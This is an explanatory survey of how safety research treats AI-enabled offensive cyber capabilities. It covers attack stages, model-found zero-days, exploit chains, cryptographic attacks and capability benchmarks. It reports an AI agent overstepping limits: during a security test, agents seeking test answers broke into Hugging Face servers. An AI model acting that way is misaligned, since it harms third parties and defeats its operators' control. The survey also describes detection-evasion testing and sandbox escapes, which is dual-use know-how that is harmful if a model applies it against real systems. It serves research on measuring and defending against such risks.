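# How safety research treats AI-enabled offensive cyber capabilities

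## Vulnerabilities, exploits and AI agents: the background

AI-enabled offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and break into computer networks, with or without a person directing each step. AI safety researchers now give it a lot of attention because the strongest models have it to a serious degree. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls and without human help. Real attackers also use AI, often cheap models that anyone can download. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security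 Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The same models also help people who repair software find flaws, so removing the ability to prevent harm would hinder that work too.

### How an attack proceeds

Security professionals describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) scores AI models by how far they get through seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective.

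During reconnaissance, the attacker learns what systems the target runs and which can be reached from the internet. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps through a flaw in one of those systems or with an employee's stolen password. A foothold lets the attacker come back if the first connection drops. The first machine is seldom the one the attacker wants, and an ordinary account on it can do very little. So the attacker looks for passwords and other credentials, moves up from an ordinary account to an administrator's (privilege escalation) and crosses from one machine to the next (lateral movement). The objective might be to copy data, lock files for ransom or shut something down.

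An attack takes more than doing one of these things well, so for some years there was fair reason to be calm about AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with more than 100 experts, found that AI systems helped at several stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. This finding was soon dated, because in April AISI reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish.

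AI reduces the skilled labour needed at each stage of an attack, but the stages themselves have not changed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and unlikely to alter their goals. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) points to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may not have thought these targets worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort.

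### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is like a defect in a model of door lock, used by thousands of offices, that lets a key of a certain odd shape open every one. While the software's maker does not know about the vulnerability, it is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as running commands on the target. It corresponds to the odd key. If that key opens only the lobby, and the lift and filing room have different locks with different defects, an intruder needs several keys in the right order. Security researchers call a sequence of exploits used this way an *exploit chain*.

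A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the organizations that install it, and many don't for months. In the meantime, the vulnerability is public knowledge. Researchers call a vulnerability that is known but not yet widely patched an N-day.

Many vulnerabilities never become useful to an attacker. Some only crash a program, and others sit behind defences that stop the attacker from going further. Many attacks also don't need an exploit, such as those that use a password someone left exposed.

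Publishing a software flaw immediately would help attackers exploit it before it is fixed, while keeping it secret would leave users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes only after they have had time to fix the flaw. Without a deadline, the maintainers could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set theirs at no later than 90 plus 45 days after the report. For flaws they had not yet disclosed, they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once the document is published, readers can use the hash to check that the team had not changed it.

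Coordinated disclosure developed when people found flaws at human speed, and it is now under strain. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because human experts checked the most severe reports first to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unverified ones. By the autumn, the volume of repairs had grown too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

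### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it cannot run a program or open a network connection. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends or the budget runs out. In AISI's December test, the faster model's median run took 15.4 hours (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

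The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Some researchers call it a harness. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, defines an agent system as a model combined with a harness that provides tools and executes the model's actions. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large AI firms as members, also counts the execution environment and the external tools as separate layers. Separating them is useful because the model and its scaffold fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas engineers can put fixed limits on the environment and the tools. For example, a model running on a machine that truly has no route to the internet cannot get online, whatever it attempts.

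Scaffolds can be simple. Carlini and colleagues used one that placed a program and its source code in a container (a sealed-off computing environment) with no internet access, and gave the model about a paragraph of instructions, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent then read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Another copy of the model reviewed each report and dropped the trivial ones. This scaffold contains little security expertise, so most of the expertise must come from the model.

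The scaffold affects what a model appears able to do. Bengio and colleagues note that outside parties have reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. Any claim that a model "can" or "cannot" do something in this field therefore refers to the model with a particular set of tools and time limit.

### Why a coding model learns to break software

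Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for them.

To repair a bug, a programmer has to work out where the code's behaviour departs from what its author meant. Finding a vulnerability requires the same work, plus determining whether an outsider can cause that departure on purpose. Better reasoning helps because the cause and the effect may be thousands of lines apart. Greater autonomy helps because most guesses are wrong, and an agent that gives up after a few will find very little.

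Security work also suits agents because many of the results are easy to check. For errors in how a program handles memory, a common source of serious vulnerabilities, standard tools can confirm whether a reported bug is real. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, produced 112 bug reports for the Firefox browser, all of them genuine. An agent can use that kind of feedback to discard its own mistakes, which it could not do when drafting a legal opinion, for example.

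The claim that the skills emerged without explicit training rests on the company's own account, and a model "not explicitly trained" in them could still have learned from a good deal of security writing in its training text. Bengio and colleagues credit large training datasets for AI systems' skill at finding flaws in public code. But AI progress outside security is consistent with the claim. Meserole cites an early 2025 forecast that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. Meserole concludes that the new cyber capabilities followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone.

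That is probably right about general skill but a little too reassuring about security. A score already close to 100% can't show a jump in ability. Carlini and colleagues put Opus 4.6's success rate at writing working exploits without help near zero, only a month before they described a model that wrote them routinely. A steady rise in general ability can make a model quite suddenly capable of a particular task. Developers therefore can't keep hacking ability out of a model just by leaving it out of the training goals, and each better programming assistant is likely to be better at breaking into systems too.

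### One request, two purposes

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might type this before a product launch in order to fix any flaws, and an attacker might type the same words after copying in somebody else's code. The model cannot tell from the conversation who owns the code or what the user will do with the answer.

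The skill is *dual use*, meaning it serves both attack and defence. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as a request to steal credentials. The many remaining requests could come from either a defender or an attacker, so refusing them turns defenders away, while complying may help an attacker. Reading these requests more closely does not show which it is, so developers have begun to consider who is asking.

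Attackers and defenders may not gain equally. Carlini and colleagues are hopeful because of the history of fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with random input to find faults. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team expects language models to follow the same course eventually, but grants that attackers could gain an advantage in the short term if laboratories release models carelessly. Dave Chismon of the NCSC is more pessimistic about the present. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Bengio and colleagues give one reason, which is that there are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools. This holds back organisations such as hospitals and power companies, but not criminals.

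These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Carlini and colleagues mostly discuss skill, while Chismon mostly discusses the freedom to use it. The evidence on skill is mixed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested AI agents at attacking and repairing software in five environments. Whether they did better at attack or repair depended on the environment, the agent system and the type of weakness, so an overall verdict on whether AI "favours" attackers would hide most of the detail. A repair that stopped the original exploit could also fail against the next one.

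### Misuse and unsanctioned action

Safety researchers worry about harm that no person intends, as well as harm from people with bad intentions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes malicious actors who use a model from a model that takes unauthorised actions itself, and requires protection against both. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunction for AI risks in general.

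In *misuse*, a user deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Refusals, account bans and identity checks are sensible defenses because they can keep that user from getting the model's help. An *unsanctioned action* is something an agent does outside the task and limits that its operators intended. The agent may be using improper means to carry out a legitimate task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were looking for the answers to a security test broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No identity check would have stopped the break-in, because the company running the test was a legitimate user.

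The two dangers also begin at different times. A developer can prevent most misuse by outsiders while it keeps a model in-house, as long as nobody steals it. Unsanctioned action can happen during training or internal testing, before anyone has decided whether to release the model, so OpenAI applies its protections against it to development as well as deployment.

Misuse by people and unsanctioned action by AI agents draw on the same ability, so a single test of what a model can break into is informative about both. The harm from misuse also depends on how many people want to attack something and how much they could already do without the model. The harm from unsanctioned action also depends on how often an agent oversteps when it has the chance, and whether anyone is watching when it does.

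### Timeline

- **September to December 2023:** Anthropic and then OpenAI publish the first developer frameworks that tie stronger protections to a model's level of ability.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives access first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents compromise Hugging Face servers during a security test.
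- **September 2026:** OpenAI rates a model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.
- **December 2026:** AISI reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run.

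## What AI systems have been shown to do

The most useful evidence comes from tests on real software, because a model may solve an old puzzle just by remembering the answer. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-days, flaws that nobody had found before, once Mythos Preview had nearly maxed out their benchmarks. Coordinated disclosure delays the details of such findings, so outsiders have to take many of these results on trust for a while, and it matters who checked each one.

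### Finding vulnerabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest that the company could discuss was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

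Maintainers have fixed both flaws. Neither is known to give an intruder control of a machine, and Carlini and colleagues do not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical. The flaws' age reflects how hard they were to spot rather than how much damage they could do.

People contributed almost nothing to these searches after the opening request. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, at a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total cost is the fairer figure. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

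The model also found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware without access to the source code. None of these flaws had a public fix in April, so the only evidence for them was Anthropic's own account.

By early April, security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's thousands of reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues projected that, if this agreement held, the full set would contain more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

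That projection is less reliable than the percentages make it look. The contractors saw the most severe reports first, so the 198 were not a random sample. They also worked for Anthropic, though they had good reason to reject bad reports, because maintainers would soon have complained. No independent body seems to have counted how many of the rest are real.

Anthropic had earlier attributed more than 500 high-severity flaws to Claude Opus 4.6. That total is hard to compare with the thousands attributed to Mythos Preview, because totals depend on how much code each model searched and how much money was spent on the search. In a fairer comparison, Carlini and colleagues gave both models one pass over the same thousand or so open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused about twice as many of the milder crashes. The models differed more in their ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview took complete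 control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any.

Irregular, a security lab that worked with OpenAI, has since reported similar findings for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had the model look for vulnerabilities in current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

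### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The clearest case of a complete, unaided exploit involves FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of the server without an account. This took several hours, with no human help after the initial request. An outside security firm had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

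Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Mozilla Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and it turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. These worked against the engine alone, without the browser's other defences, so they would not necessarily let an attacker take over a Firefox user's computer.

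The team also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain higher privileges with them succeeded. It might have read about some of these flaws in training, but the team doubts that this explains the results, since the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

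Two anecdotes concern how much expertise an attacker would need. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit and had a working one the next morning. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, said that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Neither anecdote includes a success rate, so they show that the model can write such exploits but not how often it succeeds.

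After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit because the kernel has several layers of defence. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware, but failed to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that set a hard barrier to remain useful. They worry more about defences that mainly make an attack tedious, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale.

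### Combining exploits into chains

A browser runs web pages in a *sandbox*, a compartment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the code inside the sandbox still has to escape it, and may then need another exploit to get past the operating system's limits on ordinary users.

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three and sometimes four Linux vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary account to complete control of the machine. They also describe a web page that would give an attacker write access to the core of a visitor's operating system. People were more involved in that attack. The model produced the first part alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the result more severe.

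OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's security experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating-system kernel. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas, point to a promising part of the code or steer the model away from a dead end. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that can work in parallel).

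Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. According to OpenAI, opening a single file in the browser let the attack run commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

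OpenAI does not give a cost for either attack. The elapsed time also understates the work, since 64 subagents running for 41 hours would amount to about 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers but has not named the products, because some users may still be running unpatched copies. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's most difficult challenges. Astra did break into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it.

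The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI let a large group of agents with web access work on two targets, sometimes for a day or more, while Irregular ran 226 challenges without public internet access. They also did not share a definition of "hardened". Astra can evidently break some well-defended products given enough time and computing power, but an attacker could not count on it to break a particular one.

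Neither account describes a security team monitoring the target and responding, as a large company's might. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, Astra averaged 52%, compared with 51% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's scores in exploitation and simulated network attacks rose to 100%, so the ability to avoid detection has improved less than the ability to break in.

### Breaking cryptographic schemes

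Most security flaws in cryptography are programming mistakes, which a patch can fix. Mythos Preview found several in popular cryptographic libraries. A flaw in a scheme's underlying mathematics is more serious because every correct implementation has it.

HAWK, a proposed *digital signature* scheme, had a flaw of this mathematical kind. Such schemes prove who sent a message, and its designers meant HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, had evaluated it for 18 months before moving it forward in May (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented a much faster attack, which Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but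 did not specialize in this branch of cryptography. Most of the human advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

For the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers published as a practice target for attackers, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should recover a working key for this version in under four hours on a large server. The versions intended for real use still require far too much computation to break. The estimate for HAWK-512, for instance, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still more than any existing computer could carry out.

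Anyone can check this result by running the code and seeing whether the recovered key signs a message correctly. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its publication. The HAWK team, with whom Anthropic had shared the attack in June, also confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the day after publication, because larger keys would have restored the security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

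Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on a similar attack, thinks the attack on HAWK needed only one modest new step. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Leo Ducas adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person also reached similar results later that week. The model therefore completed work that specialists had nearly finished, but this is still a considerable achievement for a non-specialist with an AI model and 60 hours, given that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review.

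The other main result in Anthropic's July account concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack shortened versions to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, again for about $100,000. The attack is still useless in practice because the defender would first have to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

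The researcher contributed mostly persistence. The model at first responded that improving on existing attacks was impossible, and the researcher kept telling it to look for something new. Finding the improved attack took about a week. Two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct, since nobody can run an attack of that size from start to finish. Checking results may well slow this kind of research more than the cost of the models does.

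*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes November results in which the agents, working with cryptographers, made two attacks on these keys cheaper. RSA is an older and very common cryptographic scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Keys of 2,048 bits or more, which most systems now use, remain secure.

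One attack forges signatures without recovering the key. People had already shown this was possible, as TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described in September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI留给密码学的时间不多了* (2026), reports that DeepMind's agents repeated an earlier forgery calculation with the same algorithm and cut the computing from 1,380 core-years (one core-year is one processor core working for a year) to 391. With many processors, the job took less than four days.

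The other attack factors keys in bulk. The team estimates that, after a large shared calculation, each additional 1,024-bit key would take about a thirtieth of the work that comparable methods needed before. The attack helps only someone who wants to break many keys.

The forgery result came from better engineering rather than a new algorithm, and so did two factoring records set in September. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes how a team at the software company Cognition used its coding agent to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in about three weeks with roughly $400,000 of computing. The paper estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million, and that a 2,048-bit key is still around a hundred billion times out of reach for ordinary computers. Closing a gap that large would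 take a better algorithm rather than faster engineering.

### Were the claims inflated?

OpenAI called Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and then restricted its own cyber model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. That reversal weakens the accusation, but the accusation could still be right, because a company that sells AI models benefits when people think they are extraordinarily powerful. The April count of "thousands" of flaws came from Anthropic itself, and the hashes it published can't prove that the undisclosed ones are serious.

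Later evidence has supported the claim about skill. The HAWK designers accepted the attack, though they had strong reason to defend their work. Irregular, working with OpenAI, found that a rival company's model could also discover zero-days in real products. OpenAI's own results for Astra are weaker support than they might seem, because both companies benefit from the impression that their models are skilled. AISI has less at stake, and its result for Mythos Preview on a simulated network also supports the claim.

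The count is still mostly Anthropic's estimate. That matters a lot to the maintainers who have to fix the flaws, but less for judging how dangerous the model is, since one unknown flaw in a widely used system can be enough for an attacker.

By late November, the boldest claims came from people outside the AI companies. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported speculation that a lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into it. No lab has announced such a break. In early December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use" (quoted in Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*). The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

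Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished discoveries at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the official warnings, but rejects the word "cracked". The companies may therefore know of stronger attacks than they have published.

### Evidence and gaps

| Capability | Strongest public evidence | What has not been shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg that people had missed for decades, and maintainers fixed them | Independent confirmation of the thousands of other findings |
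| Writing exploits | Mythos Preview took full control of a FreeBSD server with no human help after the initial request | A working remote exploit against the Linux kernel |
| Combining exploits | Astra broke out of the stable release of a major browser after 41 hours in total | Reliable success against fully hardened products, or success against a security team that fights back |
| Avoiding detection | Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tests | Staying hidden throughout a long intrusion while defenders are looking |
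| Breaking cryptography | HAWK's designers confirmed Mythos Preview's attack and withdrew the scheme | A practical break of full AES or 2,048-bit RSA |

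## How attack capability is measured

Mythos Preview's discovery of the OpenBSD flaw is strong evidence that it can find bugs that people missed, but the flaw is a poor test for comparing it with the next model, whose training data may describe the flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* adds that the outcome of any search for zero-days depends on the system the researchers chose, the tools they supplied, the timing and luck. Testers who want comparable numbers give every model the same target, tools and budget, and use software to check whether the attack worked.

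The tests differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include. Capture-the-flag tasks isolate single skills, exploit-writing benchmarks use past flaws in real software, and cyber ranges simulate a whole network. Tests of each type have become too easy for models within months, so testers have had to keep building harder ones.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, the flag. The model might receive the address of a small web application, or a compiled program without its source code. It then works with ordinary tools until it submits the flag or runs out of budget. Scoring only requires checking whether the submitted string matches the flag, which is too long to guess.

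AISI has a large collection of these tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that they cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. Puzzles are also easier than real targets because the solver knows that a weakness exists, and the scores don't reflect this difference. Someone probing a company's server may spend days on software that has no usable flaw.

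According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. Scores on Irregular's short single-skill tasks had even less room to rise. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Astra later reached 100% on both.

Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it. Such a test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, but it can still show whether a smaller model has reached a known level. Capture-the-flag tasks were likely to saturate early because they are short and need no long plan, and an agent can tell immediately whether it has succeeded.

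### Writing exploits for known flaws

Other benchmarks use flaws found in real software and since patched. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that such an input proves that a flaw is real and reachable, but not that an attacker can do harm with it. Two harder benchmarks, which test whether a model can write a working exploit, appeared within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement.

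Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench to test what a model can do after it triggers a flaw. The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. The patch shows roughly where the flaw is, so ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits flaws but provides little evidence about how well it finds them.

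Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The lowest capabilities involve little more than reaching and triggering the flaw. At the highest level, the model can run any code in the whole V8 process, which in a browser is like controlling an entire tab.

Software, rather than a person or language model, grades the attempts. For the lower tiers, it runs each attempt on both the vulnerable and the patched engine and compares the results. For the higher tiers, it sets a challenge that only a working exploit can complete, then repeats the challenge with the engine's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that happened to work once.

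Each model got 300 turns per attempt and three attempts per flaw, with and without extra prompts about using its budget well. In May, all the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but those older than Opus 4.6 could do almost nothing more with them. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to reach that tier did so on two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts themselves, so the fact that Anthropic tested its own models is not a reason to doubt the results.

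ExploitGym covers much more software, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of open-source projects. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions developed it as a successor to CyberGym. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a newly generated flag.

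Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 36. Some targets contain an easier flaw than the intended one, so a second model reviews each success and counts only those that used the intended flaw. That left 157 for Mythos Preview, or about 17% of the tasks, and 15 for Opus 4.6. The stricter count is better for comparing models at a defined task, but the full count is arguably more useful for judging danger, because a real attacker would not care which flaw gave access.

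These runs also had optional defences switched off, including V8's sandbox and the random arrangement of the kernel's memory, so the scores overstate what would work against a current, fully protected system. The two-hour limit has the opposite effect, since Astra later spent more than a day on a single browser attack.

A third benchmark, SCONE-bench, scores models by how much money they can take from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and take the funds in a simulation. With up to eight tries at each of 12 contracts, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the total has been doubling every 0.7 months across recent Anthropic models. This does not show that skill is doubling at the same rate, because one contract can hold more money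 than several others combined, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its being the only model to exploit every contract in the set.

### The trouble with a perfect score

In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Less than four months earlier, the best model had reached the top tier on about half of the flaws.

Besides the saturation problem, all 41 flaws were old and public, so a model could succeed partly from memory rather than reasoning. Irregular calls this *known-solution contamination*. The score does not show how much memory contributed. Contamination can distort scores at any level, unlike saturation, which makes a test uninformative at the top.

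OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on a port of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. MindFort, a security company, appears to describe this newer set as 20 high-severity V8 flaws across 13 stable releases of Chrome. It reports the 100% score for those 20 flaws, but the original benchmark has 41, so MindFort has probably confused the two versions.

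Factors other than memory could explain some of the 61-point gap between the scores. Newer releases of Chrome may have stronger defences, and attacking a complete release could be harder than attacking the engine in a test harness. The two sets of flaws may also differ in difficulty. With only 20 flaws, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

There is also some direct evidence that models do more than recall. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for one ExploitBench flaw that nearly always worked, while the publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same technique and dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, no public information on the technique existed for the model to copy.

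Using recent flaws is still a sensible precaution. For SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues also chose only attacks reported after the training data of every tested model ended. But recent flaws are scarce, and a benchmark with 12 or 20 problems gives noisy scores. The problems also become outdated, so its developers have to replace them before testing the next generation of models.

Scores on ExploitGym are still low enough for it to distinguish between the best models. noze reports that Astra scored 42.4%, well above Mythos Preview's 17% in May, though OpenAI may not have used the same time limit or settings.

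### Time horizons

A score of 70% on one test cannot be compared with 70% on another, and no score can rise above 100%. The *time horizon* is an attempt to avoid both problems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and security researchers have since adopted it.

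The testers first give a model many tasks of known length and record which ones it completes. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the method describes that decline with a logistic curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$. The testers choose the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's record. The same equation in another form shows why the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

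$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta(\ln h-\ln t)$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set $p$ to 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, which means that $(t/h)^{\beta}$ must equal one quarter, and

$$t_{80}=h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and $\beta$ is 1. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and its chance of completing a four-hour task is 20%. If $\beta$ were 2, success would fall more sharply around the one-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. The tasks a model can complete half the time may therefore be much longer than those it can complete 80% of the time, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

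AISI mostly uses an 80% success rate as its threshold. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Researchers then plot the best models' horizons against time and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/D}$ in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8, in a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

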